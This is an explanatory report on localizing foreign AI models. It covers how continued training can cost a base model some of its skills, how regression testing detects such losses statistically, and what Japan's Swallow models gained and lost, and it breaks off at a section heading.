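# Capability loss from localizing foreign AI models, and whether it limits changes to their values

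## What does it mean to localize a foreign model, and where do its values come in?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A small number of organizations, mostly in the United States and China, build the strongest models, which learn mainly from English and Chinese text. Governments, universities and companies elsewhere often want a model that works in their own language and setting. Many download a foreign model that its maker has released and train it further on local material. This further training is called localization, and the foreign model it starts from is called the base model. Localization can damage the base model's existing skills, and this risk may affect how much else developers are willing to change, including the model's moral and political leanings.

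The motives differ by region. Gordon (2026), in the Fortune article *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*, found that Europeans mostly want to keep personal data at home, countries in the Middle East and much of Asia hope to build a domestic industry, and smaller economies fear that a foreign supplier could cut them off. Developers usually start from someone else's model because they have too little text in their own language. Vreš, Arčon and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language*, estimate that around 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of authentic Slovene text are available for training, compared with the 30 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 4.

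### How developers build a language model

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that set how strongly each small processing unit in a network acts on the units after it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* follows the standard account, in which training software shows the network examples and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Everything the model can do, from Slovene grammar to long division, depends on the same set of weights, so training it for one purpose can disrupt its performance on another.

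Before any text reaches the network, a separate piece of software cuts it into tokens from a fixed list. Lists built mainly for English handle other scripts badly. Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation*, report that Llama 2 split the Japanese character for "cat" into three tokens, each a raw byte with no meaning of its own. For the Indian model Evon v3.3, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, found that their NVIDIA base model needed about 2.1 tokens per word for Hindi and 5.0 for Malayalam. Every extra token requires more computation, so they added 32,000 entries to the original list of 131,072. Each new entry began as the average of the older tokens that used to spell it, and then needed its own training.

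Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model reads a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this stage for a model whose data and code are all public. The developers pretrained it on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and finished with 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. A model at this point can continue almost any text, but it is a poor assistant because it may well respond to a question with a list of further questions.

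Post-training turns a pretrained model into one that answers questions. Developers train it with example answers, preferences and rewards, using much less data than in pretraining. For the small open model SmolLM3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 11.2 trillion tokens before post-training and 37.5 billion during it, about a third of one percent. The difference in time is smaller. The larger Olmo 3 model took around 47 days to pretrain and 9 days to post-train. Post-training took that long partly because the team ran each stage several times to find good settings.

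### Where a national project can step in

A localization project can enter at any of these stages, and most enter at more than one.

Continued pretraining trains the model further on next-token prediction, using a large body of local text. Fujii and colleagues used about 100 billion tokens for the first of Japan's Swallow models, and AIST, a Japanese public research institute, lists 400 billion for a later version. Developers usually keep some English in the mix to reduce the risk of forgetting, the loss of skills that the base model had. This stage adds more new language and facts to the weights than any other.

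Next, the developer trains the model on requests paired with good responses, adjusting the weights to predict only the tokens of the response. Another model may write these responses instead of speakers of the target language. In *Typhoon-S*, a Thai project, Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai (2026) had Qwen3, a large Chinese model, answer their Thai prompts, and discarded the answers that failed automatic checks. They then used distillation, in which a smaller model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for each token.

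In preference training, the model sees two or more answers to the same request, with a judgment about which is better, and learns to favour the better kind. Developers use it to shape the model's manner and principles. *Apertus* (2025), for instance, describes a Swiss model whose developers aimed to balance helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty at this stage. *mSFT* (2026) lists 939,334 example answers and 366,700 preference pairs for the 7-billion-weight version of the American model OLMo 2. Small languages often have no comparable data. Vreš and colleagues found no suitable preference data for Slovene and used a second round of chat examples instead.

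Reinforcement learning rewards the model for results. In the Indian project, the model tried each prompt sixteen times, and a program scored every try. Each try's training signal is its score minus the average of the other fifteen, divided by the standard deviation of all sixteen. If four tries succeed and score 1 while twelve fail and score 0, each success gets a signal of about +1.8 and each failure about −0.6. Training then adjusts the weights to favour whatever the successful tries had in common. Raj and colleagues rewarded mathematics, correctly structured data, multi-step office tasks and multiple-choice questions. A reward for moral or cultural judgment is harder to build, because a program can't check the answer as it can check a sum.

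A project can also merge two related versions of a model by combining their weights arithmetically, with little or no new data. In *EngGPT2* (2026), the developers merged a version trained on example answers with one also given preference training, hoping to keep the strengths of both.

The amounts vary greatly between projects. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes Jupiter-N, a British model built without any continued pretraining, unlike the three already named. Drayson used LoRA, a parameter-efficient tuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

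| Project | Base model | Continued pretraining | Example answers | Further training | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evon v3.3 (India) | NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano, before post-training | 1.27 trillion tokens | about 15.2 million | reinforcement learning on four kinds of task | Raj and colleagues |
| GaMS3 (Slovenia) | Google Gemma 3 | about 140 billion tokens, including Croatian, Bosnian, Serbian and English | over 200,000 | none | Vreš and colleagues |
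| Typhoon-S (Thailand), main experiments | Alibaba Qwen3, before post-training | none | 340,000, of which 40,000 Thai | distillation on 160,000 examples; small-scale reinforcement learning in a separate experiment | Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai |
| Jupiter-N (United Kingdom) | NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super, after post-training | none | about 116,000 | none | Drayson |

### Language, knowledge and values

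"Localizing" a model can mean changing its language skill, its local knowledge or its value defaults, and projects do not always say which. Language skill is the ability to read and write the local language well. Local knowledge covers the target country's facts, institutions and customs. Value defaults are the moral, political and cultural leanings, including refusals to answer, that a model shows when nobody instructs it otherwise.

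Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) drew this line for Indian models in *Fluent but Foreign*. They separated fluency from culture, and divided culture into practices (what people do) and values (what people believe). One of their knowledge questions is which Hindu god people worship in the form of a monkey. In another, which tests whether a model can apply a custom, a guest at a friend's home starts eating with her left hand, and the model must judge whether that is acceptable in India. A model could look up both answers. For values, they used opinion surveys, where the reference is the spread of views across a population.

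The British project shows that language and culture are separate goals. Its base model already wrote English, but Drayson still wanted British norms, and Welsh was a further goal. The training mix lists the two separately, with 1,410 examples on UK culture (1.4 million tokens) and about 57,500 involving Welsh (about 46 million tokens). The cultural examples make up roughly 0.2% of all tokens in the mix. As in the Thai project, a Qwen model wrote the answers, here with descriptions of British customs in its instructions.

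For example, a woman in Surabaya might ask a model, in Indonesian, what she should do about a job offer from a firm in Rotterdam, given that she is the eldest of three children and her father can no longer work. *CultureConverse* (2026), a test of practical assistance in East and Southeast Asia, has a separate category for this kind of filial obligation, which covers financial support, living arrangements and careers adapted to family needs.

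A model with weak language skill replies in stiff Indonesian or switches to English. One with better Indonesian but little local knowledge writes smoothly and suggests care services that her family is unlikely to find. A model that also has local knowledge can explain what the national health insurance covers, recognize *merantau*, the custom of leaving home to earn a living, and mention that relatives may expect the eldest child to take responsibility for the household. It can still begin with what she wants from her own life, treat her parents' needs as a pressure to manage, and end by assuring her that she doesn't owe anyone her career. Its grammar and facts are fine, but the assumption that she decides alone is foreign. Another model with the same facts might start with who would look after her father and suggest that she and her siblings settle that before she replies to the firm.

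Indonesians disagree about such things, so neither reply is the only Indonesian one. A project that sets out to change value defaults has to decide whose values it wants, and adding more local text does not settle that. Value defaults also extend beyond family questions to how a model treats a disputed border or a ruling party.

Researchers can measure such defaults with some effort. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten personal dilemmas to several models, including one about an eldest child and a life abroad. Two other models scored the advice on a scale from 1 (centred on the group) to 5 (centred on the individual), and Jeripity Venkata compared the scores with survey answers from the same country. The comparison is rough because a single survey item, such as one on obedience, has to represent a whole dilemma.

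*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tests a model's knowledge separately from its defaults. In one scenario, a colleague has just presented a plan full of errors, and the model must advise on giving feedback. The advice shows the model's default when the prompt names no country. Setting the scene in Thailand tests whether the model can apply what it knows about avoiding direct criticism. The researchers ask for both a choice between two options and free advice, because a model may recognize a norm when it sees it but never act on it unprompted.

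The source of the defaults is less settled. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) describes a way to distinguish two possible sources. If values come from pretraining text, a model prompted in Danish should lean towards Danish values, since Danes wrote most of the Danish text it was trained on. If they come from post-training, which is mostly in English, its Danish answers should lean towards American values.

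In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label cultural content in several public training datasets. It marked as cultural 65% of the documents in a multilingual pretraining collection, 12% of the prompts in a set of example answers, 18% in a preference set and under 1% in a reasoning set. The pretraining figure is probably too high, because they sampled 10,000 documents from each smaller language and only 100,000 from English. A text about a festival also counts as cultural even if it expresses no values. Still, the figures suggest that a model could learn about a country in pretraining but learn how to give advice in later training, where that country hardly appears.

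If so, the starting point matters. A project that starts with a finished assistant inherits whatever its maker's post-training put into it. Starting with a model that hasn't been post-trained avoids this, but foreign defaults can return if another foreign model writes the example answers used to train it.

Some developers treat changing a model's values as a separate task. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes Thomson Reuters' work on Alibaba's Qwen models. With Imperial College London, the company produced Snowdon, a version with realigned values, which the paper reports separately from the Thomson models trained for legal, tax and news work. Training meant to change a model's value defaults, as Snowdon's was, is a value intervention. It is shallow if it changes answers only on topics or in languages close to its training examples.

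### The claim in four links

A localized model might keep foreign value defaults for many reasons. One explanation blames the cost in skills, and it runs in four links:

1. Heavy training on local material costs a base model some of its English, reasoning and coding skill.
2. Changing value defaults deeply, so that the change holds across topics and languages, takes heavy training as well.
3. Developers therefore hold back from deep value change, because they fear the cost.
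4. The foreign developer's defaults survive in the localized model.

Each step in this argument can be false even if the others are true. Heavy training might cause little capability loss if developers choose their data and settings well. The loss might also be small if the base model already handles the language well and needs less training.

Teaching a model a language is a different task from changing its values. To learn Malayalam, a model needs new tokens, new grammar and many new facts, whereas changing how it weighs a daughter's career against her father's care might take only a few thousand well-chosen examples. Researchers call the loss of general skills from this second kind of training an alignment tax, and it has to be measured separately from the loss caused by language training. Developers disagree about how much training cultural adaptation requires. Vreš and colleagues believe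 that continued pretraining is essential for adapting a model to Slovene culture, while Drayson's use of 1,410 examples implies that British norms need far less. Both use "culture" for a mixture of knowledge and values, so they may disagree less than they seem to.

The link about developers concerns their motives, which a model's test scores cannot establish. A team may leave values alone because it has no preference data, because it only wanted better grammar, or because it has no mandate to choose a nation's morals. In each case, the model would keep its foreign defaults, but not because the team feared losing capabilities.

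It is also uncertain whether a model's default values survive localization. Training on hundreds of billions of tokens of local text might change them without anyone intending it. Or they might persist even in models whose developers trained heavily and accepted the capability loss, in which case developers' restraint could not explain why the values survived.

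## How can one tell that a localized model has lost skills?

The first claim in that argument, that heavy local training makes a base model lose some of its old skills, is the easiest to check. Software engineers use regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after each change to a program, to see whether they have broken anything. An English regression test does the same for a language model. The developer runs the base model and the localized model on the same benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers), with the same prompt and scoring program, and reports the difference for each skill.

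Fujii and colleagues ran this kind of test on Llama 2 and the Swallow models they built from it, using six English benchmarks. They put eight solved examples before each question (few-shot prompting), because a model without post-training may otherwise not answer in the expected form. The benchmarks differ greatly in size, and a loss must be larger to show up reliably on a small one.

| English benchmark | What it tests | Questions | Largest standard error, in points |
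|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | science and common sense | 500 | 2.24 |
| GSM8K | arithmetic word problems | 1,319 | 1.38 |
| XWINO | what a pronoun refers to | 2,325 | 1.04 |
| HellaSwag | what happens next in a scene | 10,042 | 0.50 |
| SQuAD2 | reading comprehension | 11,873 | 0.46 |
| TriviaQA | general knowledge | 17,944 | 0.37 |

None of the six benchmarks measures coding, so they would not have shown a loss of coding skill. The team added a coding benchmark, HumanEval, for later models.

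### How large a drop counts

A benchmark is only a sample of the questions one could ask, so luck affects the score. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). The largest Swallow model scored 48.4% on MGSM, a set of 250 arithmetic problems in Japanese. The formula gives √(0.484 × 0.516 / 250) = 0.032, or 3.2 points. The usual 95% range is about two standard errors either way, so the model's true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 55%. On TriviaQA the standard error is under 0.4 points whatever the score. (The table's last column assumes a score of 50%, where the error is largest.)

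The difference between two models' scores includes the sampling error of both. If each model scores about 48% on 250 questions, the difference has a standard error of 4.5 points, so a drop has to reach about 9 points to be distinguishable from chance.

Both models answered the same questions, but that calculation treats them as if they had answered different ones. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores together, so Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference question by question. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, do this with McNemar's 1947 test, which counts only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

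Suppose that, on a test of 250 problems, a localized model fails 20 that the base model solved and solves 8 that the base model failed. The score drops by 12 problems, or 4.8 points, which is too little to distinguish from noise with the first method. But if localization had done no harm, each of the 28 changed answers would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. A fair coin gives 20 or more heads in 28 tosses less than 2% of the time, so the loss is probably real. The standard error of the paired difference is 2.1 points.

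Kübler and colleagues designed their version for compressed models, which store each weight less precisely and give mostly the same answers as the original. For a model that scores 50% and changes 10% of its answers, they calculate that ignoring the pairing overstates the error by a factor of about 2.2. Localization probably changes more answers than compression does, which would reduce the advantage of pairing. If 30% of answers change, the same formula gives a factor of about 1.3.

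Some answers change between runs of the same model. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same Llama model a second time, 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong, and different hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8%. A developer can measure this noise by running the base model twice, and reduce it by averaging several attempts at each question. For HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a paired comparison at about 4 points, or 1 to 2 points with averaging.

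A small benchmark is also poor evidence that a model has kept its skills. If the 28 changed answers had split evenly between gains and losses, the measured loss would be zero, but a true loss of 4 points would still be possible. A developer who wants to show that localization preserved the model's skills has to decide beforehand how much loss is tolerable, then use enough questions to rule out a larger one.

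### What an average hides

A model that loses a tenth of its correct answers and gains as many new ones has the same score as before. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) argues that knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another. It therefore reports separately the share of questions that went from right to wrong and the share that went from wrong to right.

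Multiple-choice questions need a correction for guessing. Suppose a model scores 60% on four-option questions both before and after training. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know, and one guess in four succeeds, then getting 40% of the questions wrong implies that it guessed about another 13% correctly. After training, it will get 40% of those lucky guesses wrong. Guessing alone therefore changes about 5% of all answers from right to wrong, and about 5% from wrong to right. Harmon and colleagues subtract these from the raw counts of changed answers. The correction assumes that guesses are evenly spread and that earlier guesses don't affect later ones.

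The method was applied to almost 30 combinations of model and training. Training on example answers brought substantial gains in mathematics. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, but higher for culture and general knowledge. An average over all subjects would have offset the gains against the losses.

An average across benchmarks can also hide a large loss on one of them. With ten benchmarks, a 14-point fall on one lowers the average by only 1.4 points. In the Swallow Project's *Llama 3.3 Swallow* (2025), the Japanese average rose by 2.8 points even though the coding score fell by 14.0.

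Reporting every skill separately makes false alarms more likely. A developer who checks ten unharmed skills, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 40% chance of at least one. Pooling all the questions into a single test avoids this, but TriviaQA's 17,944 questions would then outweigh GSM8K's 1,319. Kübler and colleagues instead compare the most striking drop on any benchmark with the most striking drop in each of many simulated runs, where a coin toss decides whether each changed answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This suits localization better than pooling, because the damage may fall on a single skill.

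### Which model to compare with

Many base models come in both a pretrained and a post-trained version, and the choice between them can determine whether a localized model appears to have lost skills.

The Swallow Project, a team in Tokyo, built Qwen3 Swallow 8B by training the pretrained version of Alibaba's Qwen3 8B on Japanese and other text, then doing its own post-training. Comparing the finished model with the pretrained version can hide a loss from the Japanese training, because post-training normally improves a model. *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026) also compares the finished model with Alibaba's own post-trained Qwen3 8B, and treats the difference as a measure of the team's whole training recipe. That is the right comparison for a ministry choosing between the localized model and the original. But a lower score doesn't prove forgetting, since Alibaba's post-training may have been better.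 To isolate the effect of the Japanese text, someone would have to give the original pretrained model the same post-training and compare the two results.

The 32-billion-weight version avoids part of this difficulty because its starting point is also Alibaba's best version. Alibaba never released a pretrained-only version at that size, so the team started from the post-trained model.

Whether a localized model appears to have lost skills can depend on which model it is compared with. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), from the research programme AI Singapore, describes a Southeast Asian model built on the pretrained version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano. Its Thai score is 62.6, which is 0.3 points below NVIDIA's own post-trained version of Nemotron 3 Nano but 3.9 points above Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, another NVIDIA model of the same size.

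### Drops that are not lost skills

Standard errors cover only part of the possible error in a test score, and developers may understate even that part. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical testing software produces standard errors 40 to 60% too small. The Swallow team has documented three cases in which a score was far off for reasons that have little to do with the model's skill.

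The Swallow Project tested smaller Llama and Qwen models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Its method underestimated their scores by up to 30 points on some tasks, and the team decided not to publish them. *Swallow LLM Leaderboard v2* explains that the method gave the models solved examples and required the answer alone, but a reasoning model does much of its reasoning in the trace it writes before answering. The underestimate was worst on MATH and GPQA, two sets of hard mathematics and science questions. The team's new method drops the solved examples, lets the model reason at length and scores only the final answer.

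With the old method, a project that turned an ordinary base model into a local reasoning model could record a loss of skill even though the model had improved. If the base model and the local model were both reasoning models, both would score badly and a real loss could go unnoticed.

In the second case, ELYZA-Thinking, a Japanese model built on Qwen2.5, scored poorly on a coding benchmark, although its developer had reported a better result. The Swallow Project examined its answers and found formatting errors. Some answers had text directly after the marks that close a block of code, and some repeated the marker that ends the reasoning trace. The scoring program did not account for either error, so the score may understate how well the model codes.

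A programmer reading the answer would hardly notice such faults, but an automated tool that extracts the code might fail just as the scoring program did. Harmon and colleagues found a related problem in models specialized for coding, which might answer a question about the US president and then start writing code. Reporting the share of answers the scoring program can't read separately from the share that are wrong would show readers which problem a model has.

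The third case concerns natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Fujii and colleagues found that on three of five Japanese datasets for this task, the smallest Swallow model gave the same label more than 95% of the time. The correct labels were also unevenly distributed. Suppose that "follows" is correct for 55% of the questions and "contradicts" for 15%. A model that always answers "follows" scores 55%. If further training makes it always answer "contradicts", it scores 15%, even though it is no worse at inference. On two of the datasets, the model's accuracy swung by about 40 points during training as the label it gave most often changed. The team left the task out of its evaluation. Counting how often the model gave each label would have revealed the problem, but a significance test would not, because a 40-point swing on a large dataset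 is highly significant.

### What national leaderboards test

Few users will run a regression test themselves. Many rely on public leaderboards, which score many models on the same benchmarks. A leaderboard can reveal a loss of English skills only if it tests English and includes both the localized model and the model it came from.

| Leaderboard | Languages it scores | English score | Nearest to a test of values |
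|---|---|---|---|
| Swallow, May 2026 version | Japanese and English | seven benchmarks, plus conversation | none |
| Nejumi 3 | mainly Japanese | one benchmark | everyday morality, social bias |
| Nejumi 4 | Japanese | no separate category | ethics, toxicity, bias |
| SEA-HELM, 2026 version | seven Southeast Asian languages | none in the SEA-LION results | advice in Filipino situations, safety |

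The Swallow leaderboard is the only one of these that would reliably show a loss of English. The Swallow Project tests Alibaba's original Qwen3 models and their localized versions on the same English questions, which cover mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Several of its Japanese benchmarks have close English counterparts, which helps to identify which skill a model has lost. For example, if a model gets worse at science questions in English but not in Japanese, it is more likely to have lost English than science. Scores from different dates are not comparable, though. In May 2026 the team replaced the Japanese mathematics benchmark, changed the model that grades conversations and began to sample reasoning models' answers at random.

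The Nejumi leaderboard comes from Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking AI experiments. The third version, described in *Nejumi LLM Leaderboard3*, had an English category made up of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, but used only 100 questions per dataset. At a score of 50%, that gives a standard error of 5 points, which is too large to detect most of the losses a developer would worry about. *Nejumi LLM Leaderboard 4* adds categories for application development and abstract reasoning, but no longer has one for English.

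Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues (2025) designed *SEA-HELM*, with help from native speakers, to test models on Southeast Asian languages and cultures. Its overall score is an average over those languages, so a model's score could rise while its English got much worse. The 2026 version is statistically careful, with eight runs per model and a 95% confidence interval for each task, but its overall score still doesn't show losses in languages that the average leaves out. MILU, an Indian benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, has the same limit for anyone who looks only at its Indian-language scores, and it tests knowledge rather than values.

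None of these leaderboards measures value defaults directly. Nejumi 3's morality benchmark, JCommonsenseMorality, marks answers as right or wrong, so it mainly tests whether a model recognizes a Japanese norm, not whether it follows one unprompted. SEA-HELM comes closer with KALAHI, a set of situations that people in the Philippines might plausibly face. In the 2026 version, the model no longer chooses from given answers but writes its own, which another model grades against criteria for that situation. But KALAHI covers only one country, and its Filipino prompts may indicate whose norms apply.

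Developers who want to know whether a model's values have changed need their own tests, such as the Japanese company Sakana AI's test of neutrality. Paired comparison still works for this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses it to look for changes in a model's dispositions, and also checks that two samples from the same model show no difference. Each question appears in several paraphrases, which are not independent evidence, so the method counts them as one question when estimating the error. Such a test can show that a model now puts family duty ahead of a career more often than before, but not whether that is an improvement.

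## What did Japan's Swallow models gain and lose?

The Swallow Project has published such before-and-after tests of its own models since December 2023. Its researchers come from AIST and what is now the Institute of Science Tokyo. Up to May 2025 they worked with Meta's Llama series, Google's Gemma 2 and models from the French company Mistral.

The table shows average scores out of 100 before and after continued pretraining on mostly Japanese text. It excludes any later post-training. "B" stands for billions of weights.

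| Base model | Swallow version released | Japanese average | English average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | December 2023 | 32.0 to 39.4 | 49.0 to 44.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | December 2023 | 39.6 to 46.3 | 54.0 to 49.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | December 2023 | 48.3 to 55.3 | 62.7 to 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | July 2024 | 42.9 to 47.2 | 56.5 to 54.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | July 2024 | 56.8 to 59.3 | 69.1 to 67.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | October 2024 | 43.6 to 49.1 | 56.4 to 55.8 |
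| Llama 3.1 70B | October 2024 | 56.6 to 59.3 | 67.5 to 68.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | May 2025 | 34.8 to 42.1 | 43.9 to 42.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | May 2025 | 50.0 to 55.8 | 59.7 to 59.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | May 2025 | 54.6 to 59.4 | 64.5 to 65.5 |

Each row compares two models on the same benchmarks, but the benchmarks differ between rows. The Llama 2 averages cover eight Japanese and six English benchmarks, while the later averages cover ten Japanese and nine or ten English benchmarks, including coding.

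### Llama 2

About 90% of Llama 2's pretraining text was English and only about 0.1% was Japanese, according to the Swallow LLM team. Fujii and colleagues trained the model on about 100 billion more tokens, of which 90% were Japanese, almost all from web pages. Another 5% came from English web pages and 5% from English scientific papers.

The Japanese average rose by about 7 points at every size. The largest gains were in knowledge of Japan. On NIILC, a set of encyclopedia questions in Japanese, the 7B model went from 34.1 to 59.7 and the 70B model from 52.6 to 69.6.

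The average score on the English tests fell by 5.0 points at 7B, 4.8 at 13B and 2.3 at 70B. At the two smaller sizes, about half of the total loss came from TriviaQA, the general-knowledge test. Scores on it dropped from 62.7 to 48.4 at 7B, from 72.6 to 58.5 at 13B, and from 82.4 to 77.6 at 70B. The test is large enough that chance cannot explain these drops.

Scores for arithmetic in English fell less. On GSM8K they went from 14.1 to 11.3, from 24.0 to 20.4 and from 52.8 to 48.7. Each drop is only slightly more than twice its standard error, but the score fell in all three comparisons.

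The Japanese arithmetic test, MGSM, uses translated GSM8K problems. The three models' scores on it rose from 7.6 to 12.4, from 13.2 to 20.4 and from 35.6 to 48.4. After training, each model did about equally well in both languages, with the 70B model scoring 48.7 in English and 48.4 in Japanese. The English scores alone therefore don't show that the models became worse at arithmetic in general. Fujii and colleagues, however, concluded that Llama 2's reasoning ability in English had not fully carried over to Japanese.

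Translation into Japanese improved by 15 to 41%, but translation into English got worse by 4 to 13%. This loss was apparently easy to repair. In a separate experiment, the team added about 22 million paired Japanese and English sentences to the training text. Translation into English was 14 to 51% better than in the same model trained without them, and other skills showed no consistent change.

The original tests left out coding, so they missed the worst loss. When the team later retested the models for Swallow LLM's *Llama3 Swallow* (2024), the 7B model scored 4.0 on the coding test HumanEval, down from Llama 2's 13.5. That is equivalent to solving about 7 of the 164 problems instead of 22. On JHumanEval, which poses the problems in Japanese, the score fell from 12.5 to 1.8. The 70B model dropped less, from 31.5 to 24.1 in English and from 28.4 to 22.6 in Japanese. The training mix included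 no collection of source code, so the loss is not surprising.

### How the team chose the language mix

Before the main run, Fujii and colleagues compared two training mixes, one half Japanese and half English, the other nine parts Japanese to one part English. After about 20 billion tokens of training, the 9:1 mix had a slightly higher average score on the Japanese tests, so they adopted it. They did not use English scores to choose between the mixes.

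The Swallow team knew that forgetting was a risk. They cite a 2022 study by Scialom and colleagues in which replaying 1% of the original training data was enough to prevent severe forgetting. But Llama 2's training data was unavailable, so the team substituted other English text, and they didn't have the budget to test more ratios. Their choice of 9:1 is therefore poor evidence about how much English a model needs to keep its old skills. A half-English mix might have protected the model's TriviaQA score with very little loss in Japanese, since the gap in Japanese performance between the two mixes was small.

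An older Swallow LLM project page gives the ratio as 1:1 in a passage on the decline in English and as 9:1 further down. The paper gives 9:1 in both its list of training text and its description of the preliminary test, so the 1:1 figure is almost certainly a mistake.

Later models used much less Japanese. *継続事前学習による推論型大規模言語モデルの構築* (Okazaki, 2026) lists the training data for the 2026 Qwen3 and GPT-OSS versions as 45% Japanese web text, 20% English web text, and 35% mathematics, code, and questions answered with a reasoning trace. The English web text was included to prevent forgetting.

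### Adding mathematics and code

The team changed its training text after the first models turned out weak at arithmetic and programming. For Llama 3, it added web pages about mathematics, mathematical source code, paired Japanese and English sentences, and Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-like texts written by a language model (Swallow LLM, 2024). To test three of these additions, it retrained the 8B model without each in turn. Cosmopedia helped with arithmetic and coding in both languages, and the paired sentences helped with translation. The only effect of the mathematical web pages was a minor difference in coding, probably because the same material had already been used to write Cosmopedia.

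The next table shows how many points each test score changed for four models of similar size. The Mistral version came out in March 2024, between the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. The last column comes from Swallow LLM's *Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B v0.1* and the others from *Llama3 Swallow*.

| Skill | Test | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, English | TriviaQA | −14.6 | −10.4 | −5.5 | −3.1 |
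| Exam questions, English | MMLU | −6.7 | −7.5 | −3.6 | −2.9 |
| Arithmetic, English | GSM8K | −3.0 | −11.8 | −0.6 | +0.5 |
| Coding, English | HumanEval | −9.5 | −1.1 | −4.7 | −0.7 |
| Coding, Japanese | JHumanEval | −10.7 | −2.6 | −4.2 | −4.6 |
| Arithmetic, Japanese | MGSM | +6.8 | +5.2 | +9.2 | +10.4 |
| Encyclopedia questions, Japanese | NIILC | +26.2 | +29.6 | +16.4 | +19.6 |

(The Llama 2 figures differ slightly from the earlier ones. The team had moved to newer testing software and, on the six original English tests, now gave four solved examples per question instead of eight.)

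English knowledge fell every time, though the loss on TriviaQA shrank with each new model. Changes in arithmetic and coding were less predictable. The Mistral version lost almost 12 points in English arithmetic but hardly any coding skill, whereas the Llama 2 7B version lost most of its already weak coding skill. The Llama 3.1 version kept both skills in English but lost 4.6 points on JHumanEval, where the programming problems are in Japanese. JHumanEval has only 164 problems, so a drop of that size in any single column could be luck, but scores fell in all four columns.

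A comparison with another developer's model helps show how much the training recipe matters. Llama 3 Youko 8B is also a Japanese adaptation of Llama 3 8B, and the Swallow team ran the same tests on it. It scored 35.7 on GSM8K, compared with 49.4 for Llama 3 and 48.8 for the Swallow version. On HumanEval it scored 27.9, compared with 37.9 for Llama 3 and 33.2 for Swallow. Despite these larger losses, its Japanese average was 3 points below Swallow's.

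The 70B model's English average fell by 1.6 points, mostly because of one test. Swallow LLM reports that the model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, difficult reasoning tasks for which the model writes out its steps, fell from 82.7 to 73.5. Scores on the other eight tests fell by an average of 0.6 points.

Much of that reasoning loss disappeared after post-training. The Swallow assistant scored 81.5 on the same test and Meta's own assistant scored 83.3, according to NVIDIA's *llama 3 swallow 70b instruct v01*. The pretrained version may have had the skill all along but presented its answers badly. Meta's post-training may also have restored the skill, because the team had added its effect to Swallow using a chat vector (the difference in weights between Meta's post-trained and pretrained versions). A gap remained in coding, where Swallow scored 68.9 on HumanEval and Meta's assistant scored 75.6.

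### What Japanese text does by itself

The English, mathematics and code in the released models' training data may all have offset some of the damage. In two preliminary experiments, the team left them out and trained Llama 3 8B on 50 billion tokens of Japanese text, varying only the kind of text. About 1.7 billion of those tokens always came from Japanese Wikipedia.

Swallow Project reports four such runs. With ordinary web text, the coding score on JHumanEval fell from 33.1 to 23.9, Japanese arithmetic barely changed, from 33.2 to 32.8, and NIILC rose from 40.0 to 56.3. The team then had a language model rewrite educational web pages as questions and answers. Training on the rewritten pages raised arithmetic to 40.4 and NIILC to 63.5, and limited the fall in coding to 5.5 points. Training on both the rewritten and original pages raised arithmetic to 41.6, but coding fell to 25.4.

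The other experiment, in Swallow LLM's *Llama 3.1 Swallow* (2024), compared three ways of filtering web pages. Coding scores ended between 22.3 and 24.1. The arithmetic score was 34.4 with the old filter, but 27.2 and 28.4 with two new filters that favoured educational pages. The new filters also improved Japanese knowledge and translation. On 250 problems, a drop from 33.2 to 27.2 is about one and a half standard errors, ignoring that both scores come from the same questions, so it may be due to chance. The team still counted on Cosmopedia to make up for the drop in the final model.

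Coding scores fell by 5.5 to 10.8 points in all seven runs, whatever the quality of the Japanese text. Arithmetic scores held steady or improved in five of them. One plausible reason is that Japanese question-and-answer text contains some reasoning with numbers but almost no programs. Both experiments tested only Japanese tasks, so they can't show how much English ability the model would lose if the training data contained no English.

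### The same base model, trained three times

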